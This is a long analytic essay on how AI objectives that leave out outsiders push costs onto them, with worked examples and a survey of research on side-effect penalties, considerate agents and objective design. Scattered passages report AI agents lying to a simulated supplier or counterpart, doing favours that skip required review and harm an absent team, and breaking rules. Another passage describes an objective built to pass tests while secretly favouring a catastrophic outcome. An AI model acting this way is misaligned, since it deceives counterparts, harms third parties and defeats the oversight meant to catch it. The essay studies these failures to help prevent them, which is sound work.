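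Li and Shi's work has a similar gap between what agents are told to do and what is measured. Their instructions for making agents more loyal include signaling firmness without fabricating anything. They score agents on leaked facts and refusals but don't separately count lies to the other side. An agent could therefore break the instructions by inventing a rival buyer and still keep a good loyalty score.

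### Developers' rules on third parties

The companies that make these models have written rules for how their models should treat outsiders. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should keep caring about the wellbeing of people other than its principals, who are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and its users. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

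The constitution also compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. When an action could cause harm, Claude should consider factors such as how severe the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether those people had consented. All of these would count in favor of the villagers downwind of the incinerator, so their interests would get some weight, though the constitution doesn't specify how much.

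The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec focus more on whose instructions a model should follow: OpenAI's rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. The Spec protects third parties mainly by limiting those instructions. One of its stated aims is to prevent serious harm to users or others, and it says models acting on someone's behalf should avoid unintended side effects, especially ones that are hard to reverse. Its main rule against lying covers misleading the user, so the Spec gives a car buyer on the other side of a deal less explicit protection than Anthropic's does.

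A limit on serious harm would probably stop an AI from poisoning a village. It gives less guidance about adding six minutes of traffic, which harms each resident slightly but may do a lot of harm in total. Anthropic's approach can in principle count small harms, but it relies on the model to weigh them well, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has.

Neither document guarantees what a model will do. Fable 5 lied to its simulated supplier less than five months after Anthropic published the constitution. The test partly created the conflict, because the model's instructions were to do whatever it took to make money. But businesses will also give models demanding targets, and the rules matter most when following them leaves the principal worse off.

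### Changing only the outsider's place

None of these tests isolates the effect of leaving someone out of the objective. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.6, but its training had also changed. El and Zou compared models before and after training, but did not compare models whose rewards covered different people. An experiment that isolated the effect would give the same model the same task several times and change only whether the objective included the outsiders.

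The waste example could serve as the task. A language model would run the city's rubbish collection and choose between keeping the old incinerator, at a cost to residents of 100, fitting filters, at a cost of 60, and shipping the waste to the village, at a cost of 10. In half the runs it would be instructed to maximise the welfare of residents, and in the other half the welfare of residents and villagers together. Everything else would stay the same, including what the model knew about the smoke. If it shipped the waste under the first instructions and fitted filters under the second, leaving the villagers out of the instructions would have caused the export.

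The experiment should also vary the harm to the village, say from 20 units in some runs to 300 in others. An AI that gave the villagers no weight would ship the waste equally often in both cases. If it shipped less often when the harm was 300, that would mean its training had given the villagers some weight that the city's instructions had not. Closing the road to the village in some runs would show whether the AI cleaned up the waste or looked for somewhere else to send it.

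The nearest existing work is *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), which is mainly about agents that help each other without going through a required review. Two agents had separate jobs in a shared codebase. One could do the other a favour by changing a file, but the obvious change would break a service belonging to an absent team. Another change would have helped just as much and harmed nobody. The agents' rewards ignored the absent team, and 43.9% of the favours harmed it. The share fell to 24.1% when the researchers added a penalty for such harm.

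This supports the idea that including the outsider in the objective matters, but telling the agents what they had broken worked about as well. Without a penalty, feedback that identified the damaging change cut the share of harmful favours to 20.7%. The city's AI would ignore such feedback, but the agents responded to it, so at least some of the original harm probably came from ignorance rather than indifference. These comparisons used only one model and 20 sequences of tasks. Results also differed between models. In the main tests, which had no penalty, hardly any of Claude Sonnet 5.5's favours harmed the absent team.

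The agents could also spare the absent team without giving up anything, because a safe change was always available. To spare the village, the city's AI would have to choose filters that cost residents 50 units more than shipping the waste, and knowing about the smoke might not be enough to make it choose them.

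## Would including everyone in the objective leave no one to carry the cost?

Including everyone would help, but someone would still be harmed. If the city's AI counted villagers and residents equally, it would stop doing the village 300 units of harm to spare residents 50. But some harm is unavoidable, and an objective can include a person and still give her too little weight. The AI would then shift harm onto her, much as it did to the villagers.

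### The argument that every boundary creates a cost sink

The argument has four steps:

1. An objective gives each party that the AI affects some weight, which may be zero.
2. Some of those weights, or the measurements they multiply, fall short of what the party is due.
3. A strong optimiser moves burdens to wherever they cost its objective least.
4. So costs collect on the parties whose weights or measurements fall short.

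An objective that adds up welfare has weights by definition. A hard limit restricts what the AI can do to outsiders, but any harm within the limit still has a weight of zero. If a council forbids its AI to send any village more than 50 tonnes of rubbish a year, the AI can't exceed 50 tonnes however much residents would gain, but it will probably send all 50 because its objective doesn't count the harm to villagers.

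Whether an objective gives someone too little weight depends on how much they are due, which is a moral question. A common standard is that a unit of harm should count the same whoever suffers it. Halving everyone's weight would then do little damage, because the AI would still compare one person's harm with another's correctly. Errors that differ from person to person would distort those comparisons, and an objective covering millions of people will almost certainly contain such errors.

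Optimisation also favours options whose harm the AI has underestimated. Suppose the AI can send its rubbish to any of 100 villages at no cost to its own residents. The rubbish would do 100 units of harm in each, but the AI's estimates are wrong by up to 30 in either direction. If it picked a village at random, it would have underestimated the harm there about half the time. Instead it picks the village with the lowest estimate, which will be close to 70. If cleaning up would cost 80, it ships the rubbish and records a saving of about 10, when the real result is a loss of 20.

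An AI that barely optimises may leave burdens where they are, as the earlier example with k showed. Even a strong optimiser doesn't always put the whole burden on one person, because harm often grows faster than the burden does.

### Splitting a burden of 11

Suppose a rubbish depot has to run noisy machinery for 11 hours a day, and can run it beside Ann's house or Ben's. The harm to each of them is the square of the hours, so each extra hour is worse than the last. The AI gives Ann a weight of 1 and Ben a weight of w, and minimises

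a² + wb², where a + b = 11

At the best split, moving a few minutes from one house to the other would not change the score. This happens when a = wb, so at a weight of 0.1, Ben gets ten times as many hours as Ann.

| Ben's weight | Ann's hours | Ben's hours | Total real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 60.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 60.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 67.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 101.0 |
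| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10.9 | 118.6 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 121.0 |

Leaving Ben out is the extreme case of counting him for too little. An AI that includes him at 0.01 treats him almost as badly, as the last two rows show. But undercounting him by a tenth, as at the top of the table, adds only 0.2 to the total harm, so designers who get the weights roughly right may have little to worry about.

That depends on the harm rising with each hour. If every hour did the same harm as the last, and as much to Ben as to Ann, all 11 hours would go to Ben at any weight below 1. Even if each hour hurt Ben more, he would still get all of them at a weight of w as long as it hurt him less than 1/w times as much as it hurt Ann. That limit is about 1.1 times at a weight of 0.9 and ten times at 0.1. At a weight of zero there is no limit, so the main practical advantage of a low weight over none is that it sets one.

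Including the villagers in the objective may not help them much if their weight is small. A small weight changes the AI's calculation exactly as much as if the same fraction of the villagers' harm came back to residents. With 300 units of harm in the village, the AI would keep shipping rubbish there as long as the villagers' weight was below a sixth.

### Counting people by their wages

An objective can cover the whole world and still give some people a tiny weight, even if nobody specifies that weight. In December 1991, World Bank staff circulated a memo signed by the bank's chief economist, Lawrence Summers, on whether the bank should encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries. The leaked text, *The Lawrence Summers Memo* (1991), gives three reasons for doing so. The first is that the cost of unhealthy pollution depends on the earnings people lose through illness and death, so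 it is lowest where wages are lowest.

Suppose fumes from a smelter will take 1,000 years of working life from its neighbours. Measured in lost earnings, the harm is $40 million if they earn $40,000 a year, but only $1 million if they earn $1,000. A planner minimising this figure would put the smelter near the poorer neighbours even if the fumes there took 30,000 years of working life. Both groups are included in the calculation, but a year of a poorer worker's working life has one-fortieth of the weight.

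The second reason is that the first few units of pollution probably do little harm, so thinly populated countries with clean air can take some. The third is that demand for a clean environment rises steeply with income. For example, people worry more about a slight risk of prostate cancer in a country where they live long enough to get it.

Lant Pritchett, a young economist who worked for Summers, later said he had written the memo. According to Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001), he described the passage as an "ironic aside" in a seven-page critique of a draft report, and said someone had removed the context before leaking it. Summers, who had signed the memo after a quick look, called the basic sentiment "obviously all wrong".

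The economists Johnson, Pecquet and Taylor (2007) defend the reasoning in earnest in *Potential gains from trade in dirty industries*, treating it as an ordinary case of gains from trade. Someone close to starving might sensibly take a better-paid job that came with some pollution, while a richer person would turn it down. They object that critics read the memo as a plan to dump waste on poor people without their consent. If the people who receive the waste agree to a price, both sides can gain, as the city and the village could have when the harm was only 20.

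The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson reply in *The Philosophical Foundations of Mainstream Normative Economics*, where they reconstruct the argument as follows. At some level of compensation, rational people in rich and poor countries would all prefer to move the pollution. Whatever well-informed, rational people prefer makes them better off. So moving the pollution and paying for it makes everyone better off, and we should adopt policies that do that.

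Hausman and McPherson find several weaknesses in the argument for moving pollution to poor countries. People may prefer things that are bad for them, and a deal can benefit both sides while still exploiting one side's poverty. A person in Nigeria might pay less than an American to avoid a crippling injury, but only because she has less money, and the injury matters just as much. The argument also compares moving pollution only with leaving it where it is, when moving money from rich countries to poor ones might do far more good. The claim that everyone gains is also doubtful, because a payment to a country may never reach the people breathing the fumes.

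They treat the prostate cancer example differently. If few people in a country live long enough to get the disease, a pollutant that causes it does less harm there, and recognising this doesn't value anyone's life less. But the harm may arrive decades later, when people live longer. Johnson and colleagues themselves report that life expectancy in developing countries rose from 40 years in 1950 to 63 in 2000. The argument fits lead even less well, because lead harmed babies born near Mexico's battery recyclers long before old age.

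Hausman and McPherson acknowledge that economists don't usually value a life by its lost earnings. They more often ask what people would pay to avoid a risk, but that amount also rises with income. Robert Frank defends the practice in *Why Is Cost-Benefit Analysis So Controversial?* with the example of a radio station that plays only music. One rich listener would pay $1,000 to switch it to talk, and two poor listeners would each pay $100 to stop the change. Frank would make the switch, raise the rich listener's taxes by $500 and cut each poor listener's by $250, which would leave all three better off.

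This is a good answer when one government can tax the winners and pay the losers, but no government can do that for Los Angeles and Lagos. An AI scored on the worldwide total in dollars would also have no reason to arrange the payment, because moving $500 from one person to another doesn't change that total.

### Who belongs on the list?

Designers could stop weighting people by their wages. They will find it harder to correct a weight when nobody knows the right one, as with animals and any future software that might be able to suffer.

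Suppose there are shrimp tanks where Ben's house was, and the AI's designers think there is a 10% chance that the noise hurts the shrimp as much as it would hurt Ben. To minimise expected harm, the AI gives the shrimp a weight of 0.1, so Ann gets 1 hour of noise and the shrimp get 10. The expected harm is 11, compared with about 33 for an equal split, so this is a reasonable bet. But if the shrimp do suffer, the real harm is 101, compared with 60.5 for an equal split. The shrimp bear nearly all of that harm, as they would if the designers had been indifferent to them rather than honestly uncertain.

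Giving full weight to everything that might suffer isn't a safe default. A farm with 100,000 hens would outweigh the nearby town of 10,000 people in most decisions, and if hens feel much less than people do, the townspeople would carry the cost. People can also copy software, so if every running copy counted as one person, a company could sway the city's decisions in its favour by renting more computers.

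Future people aren't a fixed group, because what we do affects who is born. If a child will exist only if the city builds a new estate, the AI can't compare her life on the estate with her life without it, because without it she would have no life. An AI that adds up welfare could raise its score by filling the city with people whose lives are barely worth living. One that averages welfare could raise its score by discouraging the birth of anyone likely to be less happy than average.

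Political theorists meet a similar difficulty when they ask who should have a vote. The *all-affected principle* is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who may vote. The city's decision affects the village if the city ships its rubbish but not if it fits filters, and nobody can know which it will do before the vote. Goodin proposes including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Since voters could in principle put almost anything on the agenda, this means giving nearly everyone a say in almost every decision.

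Choosing whom to include before knowing who will be affected is less of a problem for an AI's objective than for an election. A vote from someone with nothing at stake dilutes the votes of people with a lot at stake. But including such a person in an AI's objective doesn't change how plans compare, because her welfare is the same under every plan. Designers therefore don't need to predict whom the AI will affect. They can count everyone who exists and leave the AI to work out whom each plan would hurt, which makes it responsible for knowing about villages that nobody has told it about.

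### Infinitely many people

If the universe is infinite, as some cosmologists think it may be, it could contain infinitely many people with lives worth living. Their total welfare would then be infinite whether the villagers breathed smoke or not, and an AI that maximised the total would have no reason to prefer either outcome.

The AI can avoid this by adding up only the changes each plan makes. Shipping the rubbish then scores −310 and cleaning up −60, however many people live in other galaxies. This method works as long as each plan affects a finite number of people. A plan whose effects never ended might help infinitely many people by 1 unit each and harm infinitely many others by 1 unit each. The total would then depend on the order in which we counted them. It would grow without limit if we counted two helped people for every harmed one, and fall without limit if we counted two harmed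 people for every helped one, though both orders would eventually count everybody.

Discounting can produce a finite answer, but only by giving distant generations almost no weight, which again leaves them to carry the costs. An AI that manages rubbish collection can ignore this problem, but it is more serious for anyone who wants to remove an AI's time horizon and count every future person equally.

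### Harm that nobody measures

Even with a complete list of people and the correct weight for each, the AI would still need to know how they were doing. Neth describes a dilemma in which a broad objective might capture everything that matters but nobody can write it down and use it, while a narrow one is usable but leaves things out. Designers can also make mistakes without omitting anyone, for example by weighting two numbers equally because they don't know the proper weights, or by measuring one thing as a stand-in for another.

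A city might, for instance, measure illness by counting clinic visits. If 300 villagers fall ill but the nearest clinic is an hour away, perhaps only 30 go. The AI would then count only a tenth of the village's illness, which has the same effect as giving the villagers a weight of 0.1. The formula would still give everyone a weight of 1, so a council checking it for fairness would find nothing wrong. River monitoring in China had a similar effect on people who lived just downstream of the monitors.

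Designers can at least look for the people they have missed. *Boundary critique*, a method that the systems theorist Werner Ulrich published in 1983, gives them questions to ask. Ulrich built on the work of C. West Churchman, who thought that planners should see their systems through the eyes of other people, including the system's "enemies". Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, set out 12 questions, three on each of four subjects:

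- **Motivation:** whom the system benefits, what it is for and how its makers measure success.
- **Control:** who makes the decisions, what they control and what lies beyond their control.
- **Knowledge:** who provides expertise, what counts as expertise and what assures people that the system will work.
- **Legitimacy:** who speaks for people whom the system harms but doesn't involve, what chance those people have to express their interests, and how to reconcile their view of the world with everyone else's.

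Users ask each question twice, once about how things are and once about how they ought to be. In the city's case, the AI benefits residents, its makers measure success by the harmony score, and the assurance comes from air monitors that are all inside the city limits. The council finds that nobody speaks for the people the AI harms but doesn't involve. Ulrich and Reynolds call such a spokesperson a "witness".

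They have applied the method to real planning. One project was with the Makushi people of Guyana, who were affected by land-use schemes that did not involve them. In Botswana, Reynolds used the questions to evaluate three rural planning projects, partly to find the limits of their claim to be inclusive.

Ulrich and Reynolds think every plan is partial in two senses. It considers only some of what is relevant, and it serves some people better than others. In *A Brief Introduction to CSH*, Ulrich calls this selectivity unavoidable and warns that people claim too much when they know where they have drawn a boundary but don't disclose it.

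This gives some support to the idea that every objective shortchanges someone, but it doesn't show that costs will accumulate on that person. A new city park serves residents better than villagers, but it doesn't harm the village. The 12 questions also don't determine how much weight a cost should get. A witness can tell the council that the smoke makes children cough, but the council must still decide how much that matters. Some of the people affected, such as a child born in 2150, can't testify.

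*Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022) treats the final choice of boundary as a question of legitimacy rather than validity, for democratic institutions to settle once everyone can see what a plan leaves out. That seems sensible for a dispute within the city, but a dispute between the city and the village runs into Goodin's circle again, because someone first has to decide whose democracy settles it.

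### Objectives that include everything and still fail

Cross and colleagues prove that an objective could lead to a terrible outcome even if it rose whenever any single thing people care about improved, because it might trade those things off against each other at the wrong rate.

One of their examples is an AI that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its objective includes the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate figures for both. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. The owners want a compromise, but if the objective weights meals heavily enough, the AI will buy the cheapest food it can and give up satisfaction completely. It would still choose happier customers if it could serve just as many meals.

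The general result concerns the *frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. It assumes that the possible states are bounded, meaning that no attribute can rise or fall without limit. For any level of value η, some objective that rises with every attribute will drive real value to η or below when a powerful enough AI pursues it, if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less.

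No other possible state is at least as good in every respect as the worst state on the frontier, so someone can construct an objective that rewards every attribute and still ranks that state highest.

Cross and colleagues give happiness and the number of cats as examples of attributes, and their paper isn't about dividing burdens between people. Reading each attribute as one person's welfare is an interpretation, though Neth suggests it for a very similar model. His example, with the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, is about happiness and beauty, but we can again read x as a resident's welfare and y as a villager's. An AI that ignores the villager then leaves her at 0 and the resident at about 4.25. We can calculate that an AI giving her a weight of one-nineteenth or less does the same, so including her in the objective at that weight makes no difference to her.

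A small weight helps her more if her life can get worse than zero. If the floor is −10, an AI that ignores her pushes her down to it. An AI that gives her a weight of one-twentieth stops at about −0.07, because hurting her further would benefit the resident too little. She would reach −10 only if her weight were below about one in 20,000. So even a weight that is too small can protect people from harms that take a great deal from them and give others almost nothing.

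The theorem is partly reassuring. An AI that counts everything at least ends up on the frontier, so it never makes one person worse off for no gain to anyone. It can reach the worst state only if the set of possible states has an odd shape. Cross and colleagues also prove only that harmful objectives exist, and do not address how often training would produce one.

But testing might fail to catch them. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that sets two switches at a railway junction, where one of the four possible arrangements makes two trains collide. If a test lets the AI disagree with people about one arrangement in four, the AI can pass by agreeing about the three safe arrangements, even if it values the crash most of all. In a model with a continuous range of states, they prove that such an objective exists however strict the test is, as long as the test allows some error. The proof adds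 a very narrow spike to the objective at the worst possible state, so random checks almost always miss it.

They concede that an objective with such a spike isn't particularly natural, and they expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned with what people want. But an objective could plausibly give everyone fair weight in every situation its designers tried, yet give the villagers no weight in one they never thought of.

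### A sink or a sacrifice?

An AI may give one person most of a burden because it has counted everyone's harm correctly. Suppose Ben is partly deaf, so the noise does him only a tenth of the harm it would do Ann. Then the real harm is a² + b²/10, and the best split is 1 hour for Ann and 10 for Ben, for a total harm of 11. Ben got the same split when he heard perfectly well and the AI counted his harm at a tenth, so an observer who saw only the timetable couldn't tell the two cases apart.

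To tell a sacrifice from a sink, we can ask whether the burden would stay where it is if everyone were weighted correctly and the harm were measured accurately. When the rubbish does only 20 units of harm in the village, a correct calculation favors shipping it there. The villagers are then making a sacrifice and may deserve compensation. When the harm is 300, a correct calculation favors cleaning up instead, so if the rubbish is still shipped, the village is a sink. Summers's memo mixed the two kinds of case, with low wages in one paragraph and prostate cancer in another.

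A council could also ask the AI to decide again as if residents lived downwind of the village incinerator and villagers lived in the city. An AI that counted everyone correctly would make the same choice after the swap, while one that favoured residents would choose differently.

A correct sum can still be very hard on one person. If the village is always the place where rubbish does least harm, the AI will choose it every year, since the sum doesn't include who made the last sacrifice. Someone who finds this unfair can change how the objective combines people's welfare. A Rawlsian AI, which counts only the person who is worst off, would give Ann about 2.6 hours and the partly deaf Ben about 8.4 if they were otherwise equally well off. Each would then suffer 7 units of harm, and the total would rise from 11 to 14. Ann would bear an extra 6 units to spare Ben 3, and people have long disagreed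 about whether she should have to.

### Boundaries with no way across

The claim that every boundary creates a cost sink is too strong. An AI may give outsiders no weight and still do them no harm, because it has no way to affect them. A program that arranges desks in an exam hall can ignore everyone outside the hall without harming them. Summers's memo describes similar limits on exporting pollution as lamentable. Transport and power stations produce a lot of pollution but can't move their work abroad, and solid waste is expensive to ship. Those limits protected poor countries more than any concern for them in the calculation did.

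Barriers to exporting costs can weaken over time. Power companies can now buy electricity across a border instead of burning coal at home, and some of the highest estimates of carbon leakage come from this. A better planner may also find a way to export costs that its designers missed. But some boundaries will stay closed, and in those cases the argument fails at its third step because the optimiser can't move the burden anywhere.

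The argument also weakens when insiders need the outsiders. Suppose the AI ignores Ben, but he cooks Ann's dinners, so any harm to him harms her half as much. The AI then minimises a² + 0.5b², as if it had given him a weight of 0.5, and his share falls from 11 hours to 7.3. If harm to him harmed her equally, he would get 5.5 hours and there would be no sink. A city that depended this completely on its village could leave the villagers out of its objective without making them worse off.

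Both defences work best for neighbours and worst for people in the future. Leaving a bridge unrepaired passes the cost to next year's residents without transporting anything, so no toll can stop it. Nobody alive today needs anything from a child born in 2150, so the other defence is weak too.

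## What can be built into an AI whose objective leaves someone out?

Several measures help, but most protect only people whom somebody has thought to include. Designers can reward the AI for other people's welfare, penalise its side effects, count harm to outsiders as a loss, or revise its objective when a neglected harm appears. They can also make it optimise less hard by having it imitate planners. This can protect people nobody has thought of, provided those planners don't usually burden them.

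### Leaving the key for the next person

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward an AI partly for the state in which it leaves the world. The AI works alone until it finishes, and then others use whatever it has left them. Apart from a discount for time, its total reward is

R = α₁r + α₂ Σ P(V) V(s)

Here r is the reward for the AI's own task and s is the state of the world when it finishes. Each V is a *value function*, which gives the total future reward that somebody could expect from that state, and P(V) is that function's probability. The AI doesn't need to know who will come next or what they will want, as long as its value functions cover the possibilities. The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ are the weights on its own task and on everyone else's future, respectively.

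The researchers tested this in a small grid world. Two agents each had to build a box, which took wood, a hammer and the key to a factory, and there was only one key. In one version both agents worked at the same time, so the first agent received a share of the second's reward as they went along. With α₁ fixed at 1, the rewards were:

| Caring coefficient (α₂) | First agent | Second agent | Total |
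|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

An agent that gives no weight to the second agent's costs leaves without returning the key. Returning it costs the first agent 1 point and saves the second 90, so a weight just above one-ninetieth is enough to make the first agent return it. If the weight is above 1, the first agent waits until the second has finished with the key, which shifts 8 points of cost from the second agent to the first and saves nothing overall. When the second agent starts only after the first has left, a high weight makes the first agent bring in extra wood and a hammer, even though the second could have fetched them at the same cost or less.

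The villagers would need a much larger weight, above one-sixth, before the city's AI stopped sending them rubbish that does 300 units of harm.

### Average, worst case or losses only

Averaging over value functions lets a benefit to one person make up for a harm to another. If a plan lowers one village's welfare from 100 to 70 and raises another's from 50 to 90, and the AI gives each village's value function a probability of one half, the average rises from 75 to 80. Alamdari and colleagues offer two alternatives. One counts only the value function with the lowest result. The other replaces V(s) with the smaller of V(s) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so only losses count.

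| Version | Before the plan | After the plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 75 | 80 | +5 |
| Worst case | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Losses only | 75 | 60 | −15 |

The worst-case version favours the plan most strongly, because the poorer village gains. The losses-only version is the only one that counts against the plan, but it also gives the AI no reason to help anyone. In another of the researchers' examples, agents take turns playing with a doll and leave it somewhere for the next agent. An AI using the average version leaves the doll near most of the other agents. An AI using the worst-case version leaves it as close as possible to the agent furthest away. An AI using the losses-only version puts the doll back where it was, since moving it would hurt one of the others.

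Alamdari and colleagues allow a single value function to cover several people, and in that case even the losses-only version can miss a harm. A function that added the two villages together would rise from 150 to 160 and record no loss.

Caring too much about one outsider can burden another. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, describe an AI walking to an exit that Alice and Bob also want to reach. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and Alice loses 20 if anyone crosses her garden. If the AI gives Alice a weight of 0, it crosses the garden, and at 1 it walks around it. At 10 it builds a fence, which carries a penalty of 50 and forces Bob to take the long way too. Bob's weight stays at 1, but Alice's loss now counts as 200, so the AI will make Bob walk a good deal farther to prevent it.

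The AI may also put off finishing its task. In the basic version, other people's futures affect its reward only when it finishes, so if those futures look bad, it can avoid the penalty by carrying on forever. Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will still finish if every step lowers its total reward, later rewards count in full and finishing is always possible. An AI that runs a city never finishes, so the council would need the version that counts other people's rewards continuously. That version assumes that the others follow fixed habits, and the AI needs a good idea of what they want.

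The hardest part is choosing the value functions. Alamdari and colleagues suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but don't try to build a realistic set. They mention a method in which an agent estimates another's reward by imagining itself in the other's place. This works only if the two want some of the same things, and the city's AI doesn't need clean air. If smoke doesn't lower any of its value functions, the AI's objective still leaves out the harm smoke does to the villagers, whatever the value of α₂.

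### Penalties for changing the world

A designer who can't list everyone's interests might tell the AI to disturb as little as possible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities. It adds that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Alamdari and colleagues quote this remark to support counting other people's welfare directly.

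A typical side-effect penalty changes the AI's reward from r to

r − βd(s, s′)

where s is the state that the AI brings about, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how much they differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The baseline is often what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains. In the city, doing nothing leaves the old incinerator running. A penalty on every change would therefore count against the filters as well as the lorries.

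More selective penalties measure lost options. *Relative reachability* penalises the AI for cutting itself off from states it could otherwise have reached. *Attainable utility preservation* penalises it for changing its own ability to pursue a range of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the second penalty: an action that greatly affects many goals probably affects the one people care about.

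*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the penalties in attainable utility preservation and a related method based on future tasks both depend on what the AI itself could still do. They can protect outsiders from some permanent damage. If the AI poisons the village's only well, it can never again reach a state in which the well is clean, so the penalties can discourage this. But smoke that clears when the lorries stop doesn't reduce the AI's options, and neither does a child's asthma if the AI's model of the world doesn't include the child.

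### Whose options?

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure other people's options using *empowerment*, which is roughly how much a person's actions affect what happens next in the world. Suppose a woman picks one of four doors at random, and each leads to a different room. Her choice carries 2 bits of information about where she will end up. If someone rearranges the corridors so that all four doors lead to the same room, her choice carries none.

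One experiment used generated grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander walked towards their own goals, and a box in the way stopped them. The assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and its objective did not include the bystander. Compared with a reference assistant, it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. An assistant that moves a box out of the user's way and into the bystander's exports a cost on a small scale, though the measure also includes other losses of influence.

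Changing the assistant's objective greatly changed these rates, even in identical layouts. Greater ability didn't always make things worse, so a capable assistant with the right objective might help its user while doing less damage.

A penalty based on reachability can miss such losses. Suppose a manager's scheduling assistant reserves all the good meeting rooms and occasionally releases one. A colleague can still get one of them, so that state remains reachable, but she has little influence over whether she does.

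A designer could add the bystander's empowerment to the objective with its own weight. Yang and colleagues mention such an objective but study the assistant without it. Empowerment also differs from welfare, since a villager who coughs all night may still be able to go everywhere she could before. The calculation needs a model of each bystander's actions, so it leaves out anyone the designers haven't modelled.

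### Paying to avoid harm

*RLVP* (2026) shows that penalties can change how language models behave. It trained agents on system administration and customer service tasks with rules such as reading a file before changing it. Agents rewarded only for results solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every attempt. Penalizing each violation brought violations close to zero while success stayed high. On a harder test, a penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, though the small model rarely completed the tasks with or without the penalty.

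An agent can obey those rules and still succeed at its task, but sparing the village leaves residents 50 units worse off. *HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to this kind of choice, with a game in which agents must spend fuel to avoid killing animals and the task never mentions the harm.

Some designs set a fixed limit, called the *slack*, on how much task performance an AI may give up to reduce side effects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes one by Saisubramanian and co-authors, in which the AI learns a side-effect penalty from feedback but puts its task first. Suppose the council allows a slack of 20. Shipping the rubbish costs residents 10, so the AI can consider any plan that costs them up to 30. Filters cost 60, so the AI ships the rubbish whether shipping does the village 20 units of harm or 300. With a slack of 50, it would fit the filters even to spare the village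 a single unit of harm.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts the strength of the penalty while the AI is running and guarantees a limit on how often violations occur. The guarantee covers only what the definition counts as a violation. If the definition leaves out smoke outside the city, the AI can ship rubbish there every day and still stay within the limit.

### A price on outside harm

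If designers can estimate the harm to outsiders, they can add it to the objective. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, propose minimising

f(x) = g(x) + γE⁻(x) − δE⁺(x)

where g is the cost to *internal stakeholders*, whose goals already shape the objective. E⁻ and E⁺ are the harms and benefits to *external stakeholders*, and γ and δ are weights. With γ at 1 and the harm correctly estimated at 300, shipping the rubbish costs 310 and the AI fits the filters.

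The result depends on who estimates the harm. If consultants who have never visited the village put it at 40, shipping costs only 50, so the AI ships.

One of Nokhiz and colleagues' examples is a company that gives employees fixed times to use the water cooler. This shortens the queue, but employees who used to chat there no longer meet. They count as external stakeholders even though they work for the company, because the objective left out what they wanted. The revised objective adds a penalty when two employees have different times and a benefit when they share one. With 100 employees, the company would need figures for 4,950 pairs. It would adjust these figures based on team output and how satisfied employees say they are.

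But the company is looking for conversations that raise productivity, so an employee's friendships count only as far as they help the company, much as the villagers were safe only while the city needed their vegetables. Customers are also external stakeholders in the example, but the revised objective has no term for what they want.

When harm is hard to quantify, designers can set a limit instead. In the paper's hiring example, software must select candidates from every group at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's. If that group's rate is 10%, every other group's must be at least 8%. The company doesn't have to estimate what a rejected candidate loses, but someone still has to list the groups the limit covers.

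Nokhiz and colleagues would raise the weight on a harm when monitoring reveals more of it. If all the air monitors are inside the city, harm to the villagers will never raise the weight. The council could instead assume severe harm wherever it has no data, much as Europe's border charge uses high default values for imports without verified emissions. The city would then have a reason to measure the smoke in the village, although someone independent would need to check the readings. Their position paper relies on worked examples, so it doesn't establish how well external-cost terms would perform in use.

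### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing a fixed, incomplete objective eventually drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. They also proved that a series of incomplete objectives can do much better. At regular intervals, a human checks the state of the world and either gives the AI a new objective or switches it off. Each new objective covers the attributes for which a unit of resources would do the most good at that moment.

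Suppose the resident's welfare x and the villager's welfare y must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the resident starts at 4 and the villager at 2, for a total of 6. A unit of resources then does four times as much for the villager, so a human who cares equally about both would tell the AI to maximise the villager's welfare alone. The total rises until each has about 3.32. The human has to step in at that point, because otherwise the AI continues until the resident has nothing and the villager has about 4.25, a lower total than at the start.

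This requires the AI to waste nothing, so that it takes from the resident only what it needs to help the villager. Without that restriction, the AI might destroy a great deal of something its objective omits in exchange for a tiny gain. In the worst case, the human's best option is then to switch it off at once. The AI must also change the world slowly enough for the human to keep up and must not interfere with the updates. The human has to see every attribute and know how much each one matters.

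If the AI can also keep everything outside its current objective exactly as it is, the updates lead to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when there are many things to keep unchanged and some of them are unknown.

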